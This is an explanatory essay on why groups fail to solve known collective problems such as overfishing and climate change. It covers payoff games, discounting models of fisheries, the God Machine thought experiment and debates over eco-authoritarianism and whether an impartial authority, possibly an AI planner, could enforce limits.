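# Why people fail to act on known collective problems, and whether an outside authority could make them

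## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

A collective-action problem is a situation in which each party does better by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. Climate change and overfishing are the usual examples. A country benefits from a stable climate whether or not it cuts its own emissions, and a fishing fleet benefits from a healthy fish stock whether or not it limits its own catch, so each has a reason to leave the sacrifice to others. Economists, political scientists and ecologists have debated for more than half a century why some groups solve these problems and others don't.

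One explanation has become close to common sense. People know perfectly well what they ought to do about the climate and the oceans, it goes, but they will not give up what they enjoy now, so somebody who stands outside the quarrel should make the decision for them. That somebody might be a government, a world body or, in recent versions, an AI system. The explanation bundles together three statements, each of which can be true or false:

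1. People know what should be done.
2. They fail to do it because they will not forgo short-term benefits.
3. An impartial outside agent could overcome the failure.

A fisher may know that a stock is collapsing and be willing to wait for it to recover, but still go out every morning because the neighbouring boats do, so the stock collapses anyway. Even if impatience were the whole problem, an outside authority might not be more patient, and people might not obey it. The five competing views are that people know what to do but will not wait for the benefit, that only an authority above the users can stop free riding, that users can make and enforce their own limits, that the obstacle is conflict over who should bear the burden, and that an impartial AI could be the outside authority.

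### Why the claim looks right

The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) regularly reviews the world's fish stocks, a stock being a population that managers assess as one unit. Its 2026 review used data for 2,665 stocks and classed 37.6 per cent of them as overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). Xinhua's *Over one third of global marine fish stocks still overfished* (2025) reported that in June 2025 FAO put the share at 35.5 per cent and said overfishing was growing by about 1 per cent a year. The 2025 review covered slightly fewer stocks, so some of the rise may come from the change in coverage.

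Manuel Barange, who directs FAO's fisheries work, told UN News (2025), "We are extracting more than the interest the bank gives us." A fish stock grows by some amount each year, and fishers can take that growth indefinitely. If they take more, next year's growth starts from a smaller population. The world total does not show this overfishing. FAO's *SOFIA 2026* (2026) put the wild catch at about 92 million tonnes, within its range since the late 1980s.

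Overfishing looks less severe when measured by the weight of the catch than by the number of stocks. Of the catch that FAO assessed for 2023, 72.6 per cent came from sustainably fished stocks. Barange's explanation, in Mongabay, is that tuna and other lucrative stocks attract investment in management, while for a cheap fish such as the Senegalese sardinella, setting up management would be "financially crippling". Barange also named insufficient management as the biggest problem, ahead of illegal fishing. The problem Barange describes is a lack of institutions, which could exist whether or not fishers are impatient.

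In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country sets its own pledge, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly comparison of the combined pledges with these goals. The October 2026 edition projected warming of 2.6°C in 2100 if countries deliver their latest pledges in full and 2.8°C if they only continue current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had projected 2.3–2.5°C if countries delivered their pledges in full.

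There is a similar shortfall in emissions. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) compares the pledges with the most ambitious path that UNEP still considers available, on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and falls back to 1.5°C by 2100. UNEP's executive summary, which appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), adds a path that stays below 2°C.

| Cut in global emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
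|---|---|---|
| New national pledges, fully delivered | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

Under the pledges, global emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent above the 1.5°C path and 6 billion above the 2°C path. Emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes. UNEP had to redraw the 1.5°C path because the old one assumed that cuts would begin in 2020, and they did not. Measured against the old path, the same pledges would fall 25 billion tonnes short.

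Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), a separate assessment of governments' policies, reaches nearly the same conclusions. It projects 2.7°C of warming on current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, and it reports that climate action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years".

People know that emissions should fall, and roughly by how much worldwide. UNEP's 45 per cent is the middle of a range from 30 to 60. But a world total doesn't determine each country's share, so people can agree that emissions must fall and still disagree a great deal about who should cut them. By the count in Desdemona Despair, 63 countries cut their emissions over the past decade by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion.

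The statement about short-term benefits also looks plausible. *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap* (Shah, 2026) quotes Anne Olhoff, one of the UNEP authors: "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions." Impatience could explain the delay, but so could patient people waiting for somebody else to go first, and a graph of emissions would look the same in both cases.

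### Two herders and one field

A simple game shows how patient, well-informed people can still ruin something they share. Two herders graze cattle on one field. Neither can keep the other out, and grass that one herd eats is gone for the other. The field is therefore a common-pool resource, which means it is hard to keep people out and each user leaves less for the others. Fish stocks are another example, as is the atmosphere's room for further emissions if warming is to stay under a given limit.

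Each herder chooses once, without knowing what the other will do, between holding back and overgrazing. If both hold back, each gets 10. If both overgraze, each gets 0. If one overgrazes alone, that one gets 11 and the other gets −1. From one herder's side:

| | The other holds back | The other overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **I hold back** | 10 | −1 |
| **I overgraze** | 11 | 0 |

If the other herder holds back, overgrazing brings 11 instead of 10. If the other overgrazes too, it brings 0 instead of −1. Overgrazing is better by one unit either way, so a herder who cares only about these payoffs does not need to guess what the neighbour will do. The neighbour faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both overgraze and each gets 0 when each could have had 10.

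The herder who overgrazes alone is free riding, which means benefiting from what others contribute without contributing oneself. The free rider gains only one unit, while the neighbour drops from 10 to −1 and the total for the pair falls from 20 to 10.

Both herders in this game can read the whole table, and all the payoffs arrive at the same moment, so neither ignorance nor impatience can explain why the field goes bare. It is therefore a mistake to infer that people who fail to act on a known problem must have been unwilling to wait, although impatience may still contribute in any real case.

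The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the general idea famous in his 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". Jennifer Jacquet, an environmental scientist, applies it to the high seas in Policy Options. Fishing companies keep the profits from overfishing there, while everyone who will depend on the fish later shares the loss. Jacquet points to studies in which stocks that travel the high seas were under more stress than stocks that stay in national waters. We would expect this from free riding, because more fleets can reach the travelling stocks. But national waters also have a government to set limits, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of fewer fleets from the effect of government.

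### Three causes that leave the same bare field

If one herder owns the whole field, there is no free riding, but impatience can still lead to overgrazing. Suppose resting the field costs 10 this year and returns 15 in five years. The herder's choice depends on their discount rate, the yearly rate at which a person or body values a later benefit less than the same benefit now. At 5 per cent a year, 15 in five years is worth 15 / 1.05⁵, or about 11.8 today, so the herder rests the field. At 10 per cent it is worth 15 / 1.1⁵, or about 9.3, so the herder grazes it bare. Jacquet gives this impatience as the reason for doubting that private ownership always saves a resource. Most people, Jacquet writes, would take $100 today over $110 in a year, which implies a discount rate above 10 per cent.

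Impatience can also make a shared problem worse. Jacquet and colleagues asked groups of six to pool money in a game to earn a common reward, and varied when the reward arrived. Most groups succeeded when it came the next day, and a minority did when it came seven weeks later. When the money went into planting oak trees that would help the climate decades later, no group reached the target. The structure of the group problem stayed the same, so the drop in success came from the delay and, with the oaks, also from the benefit going to other people.

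Suppose the neighbour is back, and both herders are now patient and honest, so each will keep any limit they agree on. The field can feed eight cows. One herder has twelve and the other has four. The owner of twelve proposes that both halve their herds, to six and two. The owner of four proposes four each, and points out that the larger herd did most of the damage. Either deal would leave both of them better off than a bare field, but they may still argue until the grass is gone, because whoever gives in first gets the worse deal for good. The problem here is conflict over how much each herder should give up.

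Countries in climate negotiations differ in how much they contributed to the problem and how much they suffer from it. Launching the 2026 emissions report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "those least responsible are suffering first and worst", as Al-Monitor reported. UNEP notes that emissions have yet to peak in several countries with high historical emissions. Jacquet points to a limit of laboratory games, which is that costs and benefits usually fall evenly on the players. Outside the laboratory, small island states face disproportionate harm from a problem to which they barely contributed.

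Impatience, free riding and conflict over who bears the burden are hard for an outsider to tell apart, since all three produce a bare field and a lot of talk about the need for action, but they call for different remedies. To cure impatience, an outside authority would have to take a longer view than the users do, and either decide for them or pay them early for a benefit that comes late. To cure free riding, it would have to impose a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating (one unit, for the herders), even allowing for the chance of escaping the penalty. To cure conflict over the burden, it would have to divide the burden in a way that the parties accept or cannot refuse.

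An authority can be good at one of these and useless at another. A warden who can issue fines does not help the herder with twelve cows and the herder with four, because they have not yet agreed on a limit for the warden to enforce.

### What counts as an outside authority

For this test, an outside authority is a person, body or machine that is not one of the users and has the power to set and enforce limits on them. If herders write their own rules, watch each other and punish cheats themselves, that is self-governance, even if it works better than an outside authority would.

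A state can meet the definition of an outside authority over its own fishing fleets, for example when its fisheries ministry sets a total allowable catch, the yearly limit in tonnes on what fishers may take from a stock. But when states negotiate how to divide up emission cuts, the same state is only one of the parties sharing the problem. An international body would qualify if it could bind its members. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) does not qualify, because it measures the gap between pledges and goals but cannot order anyone to close it. Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own targets, which is why a pledge is officially called a "nationally determined contribution".

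An AI system can be an outside authority on the same terms. If it only works out a sensible quota and sends it to the fishers, it is an adviser. It becomes an outside authority when its quotas bind people, which for the foreseeable future probably requires a human institution to agree to enforce them. An AI planner, a system that sets allocations, taxes or limits for a group of people or simulated agents, may therefore be an outside authority or only an adviser, depending on whether anyone enforces its decisions.

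The claim also requires an impartial agent, meaning one that gives no party's interests extra weight. Impartiality does not guarantee knowledge, foresight or obedience. A judge can be impartial between two herders without knowing how much grazing the land can support. An authority that weighs all of today's users equally but leaves out future generations will be about as impatient as the users are. Even a fair, expert and far-sighted authority may find that nobody obeys it if it lacks legitimacy, the quality that makes its right to rule accepted, or worthy of acceptance, by those it rules.

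Somebody also has to set up the authority and pay for it. A hundred herders might all gain from a warden, but each might hope the other ninety-nine will pay the wages. Creating an authority meant to solve a collective-action problem is therefore a collective-action problem too, called the second-order problem.

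## The view that people know what to do but will not wait for the benefit

In *Climate Change* (2017), the philosopher Ingmar Persson almost entirely accepts the first part of the common explanation, that people know what to do. Persson argues that people can reasonably agree they ought to cut CO2 emissions a great deal, and that the hard part is getting enough of them to do it.

Persson and a fellow philosopher, Julian Savulescu, had set out the reason in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*. For most of their history, humans lived in small groups with tools that could affect only the people nearby and the near future, and our moral instincts suit that life. Technology then extended our reach much faster than those instincts could change. Their *Summary of Unfit for the Future* (2015) adds that harming people is easier than benefiting them, so the danger grows with our power.

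Persson compares a CO2 emission with a punch in the face to show how badly the instincts fit. The punch hurts at once, one person does all the harm to one visible victim, a child can see how the blow caused the pain, and most people don't throw punches every day. Emissions differ in all these ways: their worst effects may take centuries, they harm countless strangers slightly, and driving to work feels normal. One car makes no measurable difference to the temperature, but by Persson's count the world had 700 to 800 million cars.

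Delay matters in this account because people are biased towards the near future. Persson notes that when something unpleasant is postponed, we feel relief out of proportion to any added chance of escaping it. This is a persuasive description of how climate harm feels, but the evolutionary part is a hypothesis that Persson doesn't support with measurements. Most of the features in the comparison also have nothing to do with time, so even a perfectly patient driver could be indifferent to a harm that millions of people share.

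### Impatience and present bias

Psychologists and economists use the term present bias when people give extra weight to whatever happens now, on top of any steady discount rate. The lone herder who discounts at 5 per cent a year rests the field, giving up 10 now for a return worth 11.8 today. If this herder also marks down everything in the future by 30 per cent, the return is worth only 8.2, and the herder grazes the field bare.

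The same herder will happily agree to rest the field next year. Both the cost and the return are then in the future, so both take the 30 per cent markdown. The cost weighs 6.7 and the return 7.8, so the plan looks good. When next year arrives, the cost is in the present and no longer marked down, and the herder again puts off resting the field. Decades of sincere promises to cut emissions, followed by repeated delays, would fit this pattern.

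A herder with present bias has a reason to want an outside authority, because a warden could hold them to a plan they endorse. A herder who steadily discounts the future at 10 per cent a year never planned to rest the field, so they would see the warden as forcing a bad deal on them.

It is hard to say how much present bias contributes to shared problems. According to an International Monetary Fund article, people who don't understand an issue tend to discount future rewards heavily. If so, some apparent impatience is really ignorance, which counts against the view that people know what to do.

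### Passing the cost to later generations

Even people who are patient about their own lives may leave a problem to their successors. In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) starts from how long carbon stays in the air, citing the climate scientist David Archer's estimate that 17 to 33 per cent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be there in a thousand years. The people who burn the fuel get cheap energy, while much of the damage falls on people who are not yet alive.

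Gardiner imagines generations that never overlap. Every generation except the first would prefer a history in which all of them limited pollution to one in which none did. The first would give up the benefits of polluting and inherit nothing in return. Each generation also does better by polluting when its turn comes, whatever the others do. Two herders sharing a field could solve a similar problem by agreeing on penalties or returning favours, but a generation cannot punish people who have died or make a deal with people who do not exist yet. If the first generation pollutes, the second has no reason to hold back, and the same is true of each generation after it.

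Real generations overlap, and many people care what happens to their grandchildren. Gardiner accepts that overlap complicates matters but doubts that it solves the basic problem. Whether it solves the problem depends on how much people will give up for their descendants, which Gardiner's paper does not measure.

Gardiner also suspects that the present generation likes to describe climate change as free riding between countries. That description depends on each government faithfully representing all its citizens, including future ones. If governments mostly serve living citizens, they could end free riding among themselves and still settle on cuts that are far too small. They could also negotiate a weak agreement, celebrate it, and never have to admit that they were taking advantage of later generations.

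### A fishery with one owner

In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark worked out how far impatience alone would run down a fish stock. The stock has a single private owner who wants to make as much money from it as possible. In the simplest version, catching fish costs nothing and the stock x grows each year by

F(x) = r x (1 − x/K)

Here K is the carrying capacity, the largest stock the sea can support, and r is the growth rate when the stock is very small. Biologists call this logistic growth. The stock grows fastest at half the carrying capacity, so the catch that the owner can repeat every year is also largest there.

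Suppose the owner considers selling one extra tonne and keeping the stock one tonne smaller from then on. The sale brings in the price of a tonne once. It also changes every later year's growth by F′(x) = r(1 − 2x/K) tonnes, which is a loss whenever the stock is below K/2. With a discount rate of d, a yearly loss of that size for ever is equivalent to losing F′(x)/d tonnes today. The owner therefore keeps selling until F′(x) = d, which gives the most profitable stock:

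x* = K/2 × (1 − d/r)

In a fishery with a carrying capacity of 100,000 tonnes and a growth rate of 0.4, an owner with a discount rate of 5 per cent keeps 43,750 tonnes in the sea. At 20 per cent the owner keeps 25,000 tonnes, and at 40 per cent or more the owner sells every fish.

Cutting the stock from 50,000 tonnes to 25,000 gives the owner 25,000 tonnes to sell at once, but reduces the yearly catch from 10,000 tonnes to 7,500. At a discount rate of 20 per cent, losing 2,500 tonnes a year for ever is equivalent to losing 12,500 tonnes now. The owner gains twice that, so running the stock down is profitable.

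Animals whose populations grow slowly are at risk even from fairly patient owners. If a population grows by at most 5 per cent a year, an owner with a discount rate of 5 per cent would keep none of it. Clark applied this reasoning to the blue whale.

### Open access needs no impatience

Two decades earlier, the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon had found another way for a fishery to fail. He surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island in 1951, according to *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024). Catches had not risen in years, although the number of traps and fishers had grown substantially. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), Gordon explained that this happened because nobody owned the fish.

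In Gordon's model, the catch is cEP, where E is the total number of days boats spend fishing, P is the fish population and c is the share of the population one boat catches in a day. If a day's fishing costs the value of q tonnes of fish, the profit, measured in tonnes of fish, is E(cP − q). While cP is greater than q, each extra boat makes money, so more boats come and the population falls. Entry stops when cP = q and the profit is gone. If a boat catches one ten-thousandth of the population in a day, at a cost equal to one tonne of fish, that happens at 10,000 tonnes. This result does not depend on the discount rate.

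Parent and colleagues credit the biologist Milner Schaefer with combining Gordon's economics with a model of population growth three years later. With the growth curve above, a stock of 10,000 tonnes yields 3,600 tonnes a year, and catching them takes 3,600 boat-days, which cost as much as the fish are worth. A sole owner who did not discount the future would keep a stock of 55,000 tonnes and use only 1,800 boat-days a year. The owner would catch 9,900 tonnes and make a profit equal to the value of 8,100 tonnes.

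Fishing costs also discourage an impatient owner from depleting the stock, because the last fish are expensive to find. *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks* (Clark, Clarke and Munro, 1979) gives a rule for the most profitable stock size that includes this effect. The right-hand column below shows the results of applying that rule to the same fishery.

| Stock left in the sea, in tonnes | Fishing costs nothing | A boat-day costs one tonne of fish |
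|---|---|---|
| Sole owner, discount rate 0% | 50,000 | 55,000 |
| Sole owner, 5% | 43,750 | 50,000 |
| Sole owner, 20% | 25,000 | 36,800 |
| Sole owner, 40% | 0 | 25,000 |
| Open access, any discount rate | 0 | 10,000 |

As the owner's discount rate rises without limit, the stock in the right-hand column falls towards 10,000 tonnes, the open-access level. Many patient fishers with open access therefore deplete the stock as much as a single owner who cares only about the present.

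Clark's most alarming result, that deliberate extinction can be the best choice, depends on his assumptions. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser let the benefit of each extra tonne vary with the size of the harvest. They found that even when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth rate, extinction is the best choice only if the stock starts small. Rising fishing costs give less protection to fish that swim in dense schools, since boats can find them cheaply even when few remain. Fisheries economists agree that impatience lowers the most profitable stock, but they still argue about how often it lies below K/2 in real fisheries.

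### A patient body for impatient people

The calculation is the same for a fisheries ministry as for the owner. A ministry that discounted the future at 20 per cent could end free riding by setting a total allowable catch and enforcing it perfectly, but its impatience would still lead it to run the costly fishery in the table down to 36,800 tonnes.

Rebuilding a stock is harder for an elected government than protecting one. Clark and colleagues found that, in the simplest case, the most profitable course for a depleted fishery is to close it completely until the stock recovers. In this example, growing from 10,000 tonnes to 50,000 takes about five and a half years without any catch, while a British parliament lasts at most five. Gardiner argues more generally that democratic institutions look ahead only to the next election or to the length of a politician's career, and doubts that they can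 handle harms that arrive much later. BioEdge's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?* (2025) quotes Persson and Savulescu, who are more pessimistic, as thinking it "more likely that democracy will bring history to an end".

If voters and politicians are impatient, the obvious remedy is to delegate the decision to a body that plans further ahead. Many countries already do this by letting an independent central bank set interest rates. The IMF article recommends institutions that look beyond the electoral cycle, and giving future generations explicit weight in every cost-benefit analysis.

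The United Kingdom tried a version of this for the climate. The Climate Change Act 2008 created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that advises the UK and devolved governments and reports to Parliament on progress every year. The Act also introduced carbon budgets, five-year legal limits on the country's emissions, which the Committee recommends and Parliament approves long in advance. In February 2025 the Committee advised that the seventh budget should cut emissions to 87 per cent below 1990 levels by 2040, according to Carbon Brief's *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help ‘cut household costs by £1,400’* (2025). Few of the ministers who received that advice will be in office in 2040.

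The Committee takes a long view but has no power to set or enforce a limit, so it is an adviser and not an outside authority. In June 2026 it reported that the government was not cutting emissions fast enough and needed a more ambitious plan for electrification. UK Parliament's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026) announced that MPs would question its chief executive, Emma Pinchbeck, on 9 September, including on a possible weakening of the 2030 targets for electric car sales. By then the country had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the Committee had to make its case again. That case rests partly on quick rewards. Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026) opened its account of the June report with the promise that faster electrification would "put money back into people's pockets". Offering quick rewards is a sensible way to address impatient voters, but a body with the power to decide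 would not depend on it.

The Act itself is no longer safe. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won a majority. Ward (2025) reported the promise in a highly critical reply, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a motion for repeal by the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie on 2 September 2026. Such motions rarely become law, but a simple majority in a later Parliament can repeal the Act, because no British Parliament can bind the next one. The Act can make a retreat slower and more embarrassing, which may help a good deal against present bias. It protects much less against voters who have consistently decided that they do not want to pay.

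### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu have imagined an authority that impatient voters could not overrule, the God Machine, but only as a thought experiment. They do not expect anyone to build it in the foreseeable future, if ever. Their practical proposal is in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), where they argue that moral education is probably not enough to prevent catastrophe, and that researchers should look for drugs or genetic methods that strengthen people's moral motivation.

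*Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes the machine as a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only against gravely immoral acts such as murder, torture and rape, so somebody about to decide on a murder would change their mind. The machine leaves petty theft alone, because Persson and Savulescu regard interference as bad in itself and think that only preventing something worse can justify it. In their 2012 paper on the machine, quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they argue that the law already forbids serious crimes, and that the absence of victims would outweigh the loss of the ability to commit them.

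The philosopher John Harris objects that being good means choosing to do right for a reason, which requires being able to choose otherwise. Persson and Savulescu answer that if you stay in a room because you want to, without knowing that the door is locked, you stay freely. Likewise, most people under the machine would never think of murder, so it would never interfere with their decisions.

Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies that people can lose a freedom they never try to use. If officials secretly cancelled your passport, you would lose something even if you never travelled. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that if freedom means that nobody has the power to dominate you, the machine makes people unfree even if it never intervenes. This objection seems stronger because it does not depend on settling what free will is.

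Harris also asks who would review the machine's decisions. Persson and Savulescu suggest a democratically elected assembly that could add borderline acts to the list of things to prevent, or remove them. Killing and torturing innocent people would stay on the list permanently, and the machine would stop any assembly member who was about to vote to remove them. The assembly would so bring back the voters' impatience in decisions about borderline acts, while nobody could correct a mistake about the permanent ones.

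A machine that blocks only gravely immoral acts would not prevent climate change. Persson himself says that no single act contributing to climate change does noticeable harm, so the machine would let people keep driving to work. To cut emissions, it would have to interfere with driving, flying and heating, and Persson and Savulescu could no longer defend it by saying that it restricts freedom "only to a small extent".

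## The view that only an authority above the users can stop free riding

Even perfectly patient fishers will deplete a stock that anyone may fish unless something stops each of them from taking what the others leave. The oldest proposed solution is force, and the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the classic argument for it in *Leviathan* in 1651.

Hobbes thought that people with no government over them would live in a state of war, by which he meant a constant readiness to fight. Promises would not help them. If two people agree that one will act now and the other later, whoever goes first has no assurance that the other will follow and, in Hobbes's words, "does but betray himself to his enemy". Any reasonable suspicion makes such a promise void, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". His remedy was for everyone to hand over the right to govern themselves to one person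 or assembly strong enough to frighten them all into keeping their word.

This argument does not require people to be wicked. Hobbes held that reason tells everyone to seek peace and to treat others as they would want to be treated, but that a person who did so alone would become prey. For such people, an authority's power to punish is mainly a reassurance. A herder who would gladly hold back if the neighbour did fears ending up with −1, and a government that can punish the neighbour removes that fear. It also has to remove the temptation to overgraze, since each herder can get 11 by doing so while the other holds back.

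### A warden who never errs

Suppose the two herders come under a warden who sees every offence, never fines the wrong person, and charges 2 for overgrazing. From one herder's side, the payoffs are now:

| | The other holds back | The other overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **I hold back** | 10 | −1 |
| **I overgraze and pay the fine** | 9 | −2 |

With the fine, a herder who overgrazes while the neighbour holds back gets 9 instead of 11, which is less than the 10 from holding back too. If the neighbour overgrazes, joining in brings −2 and holding back brings −1. Holding back is better by one unit either way, so both herders hold back, each gets 10, and the warden never collects a fine. The herders don't need to become kinder or more patient, or to trust each other.

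Overgrazing gains a herder one unit, so any fine above 1 is enough to deter it if the warden catches everybody. A fine of 0.5 would change nothing, because a herder who overgrazed alone would still get 10.5, compared with 10 for restraint. If the warden caught only one offence in four, the fine would have to be above 4.

In "The Tragedy of the Commons", Hardin called this kind of arrangement "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He distrusted appeals to conscience because people who heed them lose ground to people who don't. His examples were everyday ones such as parking fines and taxes, which people grumble about but support. They may support them for the same reason that each herder would vote for a fine on both herders, which would raise each one's payoff from 0 to 10. A herder would not accept a fine that applied to them alone, because the neighbour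 would go on overgrazing and leave them with −1.

### Why large groups need a warden more

Two herders might reach an agreement without a warden, but a hundred probably won't. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), arguing that in a large group each member does better by leaving the work to others, even when all of them agree on the goal and how to reach it. Many social scientists had assumed that a group with a common interest will pursue it, much as a person pursues a private one.

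Suppose that draining a wet corner of a shared field costs 10 and is worth 50 in total to the herders who use it. If there are two herders, each gains 25, so either would pay for the drain alone. If there are a hundred, each gains 0.5, so nobody would pay for it alone, and at least twenty-one would have to split the cost to come out ahead. A hundred people also have far more trouble than two in finding one another, bargaining and running an organisation.

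Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to justify covering the whole cost alone. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. Groups in between may or may not act, because members notice a shirker and may react. In a latent group, people contribute only if they face what Olson called a selective incentive, a penalty for those who don't contribute or a reward for those who do. The incentive must outweigh each person's share of the cost, which is why the herders' fine has to exceed 1.

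Olson's main evidence is taxation. He observed that no major modern state has supported itself through voluntary contributions, although patriotism is powerful and nearly everyone benefits from law and order. This is good evidence that goodwill alone does not pay for large shared benefits. It is weaker evidence about what people want, because many citizens who would never donate to a defence ministry vote for parties that tax them to fund one.

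His theory also does not imply that *only* an authority can stop free riding. Some small groups manage by themselves, and a large organisation can reserve private benefits for members who pay their dues. The case for an authority is most convincing where there are many users who share little besides the resource.

### When the majority refuses

Hardin's formula requires the agreement of a majority, and majorities often refuse. In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, the political theorist Ross Mittiga (2021) cites Washington State voters' rejection of a carbon tax and the "yellow vest" protests against higher fuel taxes in France.

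Some writers have concluded that coercion must then go ahead without agreement, a position known as eco-authoritarianism. Its supporters argue that if voters will not accept limits needed for survival, people who understand the science should impose them. The economist Robert Heilbroner and the political scientist William Ophuls developed the position in the 1970s, and in 1977 Ophuls wrote that "democracy must give way to elite rule". David Shearman and Joseph Wayne Smith revived it in their 2007 book *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy*.

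The philosopher Dan Coby Shahar answered both generations of eco-authoritarian writers in "Rejecting Eco-Authoritarianism, Again". Loftus (2015) explains in *Democratic and Practical Engagements with Environmental Values* that the earlier writers had Soviet planning in the background, while the later ones looked to China. In Shahar's account, Shearman and Smith say that China's system of government has more potential to solve the environmental crisis than market liberal democracy, though they do not want the whole world to resemble China.

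Shahar grants that the rulers might be able and benevolent, but argues that they would still be unlikely to do better. Such governments must choose between ignoring what citizens want and administering the country effectively, and they have increasingly brought citizens into the political process. When they do, they give up much of the independence from public opinion that was supposed to be their advantage.

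One difficulty for an authority is finding out whom to punish. The herders' warden saw everything, but Chinese officials have a reason to hide information from the government in Beijing, because it can punish almost anyone. Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, describe how officials have switched off air-quality monitors when pollution rose, or put them in clean places. Some local authorities cut the power to hold down their emissions figures, and others made up the numbers.

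Horváth and Lovasz (2025), in *Against eco-authoritarianism and ecomodernism*, doubt more generally that governments can correct from above the unintended effects of countless small acts. This is too strong as a general rule, since a petrol tax does influence countless small acts, but a government must know how people respond to set the tax sensibly.

### The argument from emergency

Mittiga's argument is more careful than Shearman and Smith's. He distinguishes foundational legitimacy, which requires a government to keep its people safe now and in the future, from contingent legitimacy, which requires it to use power in ways they can accept. Today that usually means respecting democracy and individual rights. A government can satisfy both requirements in normal times, but they may conflict in an emergency. Mittiga argues that safety then comes first, because people cannot enjoy democracy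 in a society that has collapsed. He points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when democratic governments restricted movement and postponed elections.

Mittiga thinks climate change is, or may soon become, such an emergency. Its effects threaten food, water and peace, and little time is left to prevent the worst of them. If ordinary politics gets in the way, a government might legitimately restrict meat-heavy diets, censor climate denial, bar people with close ties to polluting industries from office, or overturn a referendum against a carbon tax. He offers this as a warning about where delay may lead, and says he is not endorsing authoritarianism. Emergency measures would have to be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the danger requires.

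Lazar and Wallace reply that legal emergency powers exist for sudden, temporary dangers that leave a legislature no time to act. Legislatures have had decades to act on climate change, and many have declined to do enough, so emergency rule would override a democratic decision. Lazar and Wallace also cite Germany's Weimar Republic, whose leaders used presidential emergency powers so often that rule by decree came to seem normal, which made it easier for Hitler to take power.

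*How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (Mittiga 2025) replies that an emergency need not be sudden or brief. If astronomers found an asteroid that would probably hit Earth at the end of the century, and stopping it took decades of work, most people would call that an emergency. This is a good reply about the meaning of the word, but it does not answer another of Lazar and Wallace's objections, that one country's emergency rule cannot be necessary unless the other big emitters act as well. A dictator can force the country's own citizens to cut emissions, but is as tempted as any other government to leave the cuts to other countries.

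### Do autocracies do better?

Shearman and Smith's case depends on authoritarian governments being better at protecting the environment. Lazar and Wallace say that democracies do more about climate change, particularly where corruption is low. They rely on studies that Mittiga had cited, but he finds no clear advantage for either kind of government in the same small literature, and thinks that corruption or economic development matters more. He notes that global emissions have grown by more than half since 1992, and that China, the United States and India account for 42.6 per cent of them. China is a one-party state, and the other two hold competitive elections.

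The results are mixed partly because democracy gives power to people who may or may not want environmental protection. The political scientist Jana von Stein (2020) argues that the effect of elections on environmental policy depends on what citizens want, and that the effect of civil liberties depends on which groups hold power in society. According to *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), a response to Lazar and Wallace, businesses that profit from carbon can capture policy in both autocracies and democracies.

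Neither side in this exchange has produced evidence that autocracies do better, which is a serious problem for Shearman and Smith. The comparison is much less relevant to the claims of Hobbes and Olson, because democracies and autocracies both have police, courts and taxes. It tests who should control the authority, but not whether people would stop free riding without one.

### Who pays the warden?

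If a warden never errs, nobody overgrazes and there are no fines, so the herders have to pay the warden's wages. Suppose a hundred herders would each gain 10 from a full-time warden who costs 200. The total gain is 1,000, or five units for every unit spent. A herder who pays a fair share of 2 adds 10 to the total gain but gets back only a hundredth of that, or 0.10. Each herder therefore does better by keeping the money, whatever the others do, and no warden is hired.

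Olson found the second-order problem in its simplest form in lobbying. Producers who want the government to keep up the price of their product must first pay for a campaign, and each has as little reason to pay as it has to cut its own output.

Twenty-five herders could fund the warden by paying 8 each and still be 2 better off, while the other seventy-five rode free. But a willing subgroup has a collective-action problem of its own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out. If one of the twenty-five stops paying, the warden does 4 per cent less work and everyone's benefit falls from 10 to 9.6. The herder who stopped is then 9.6 better off instead of 2.

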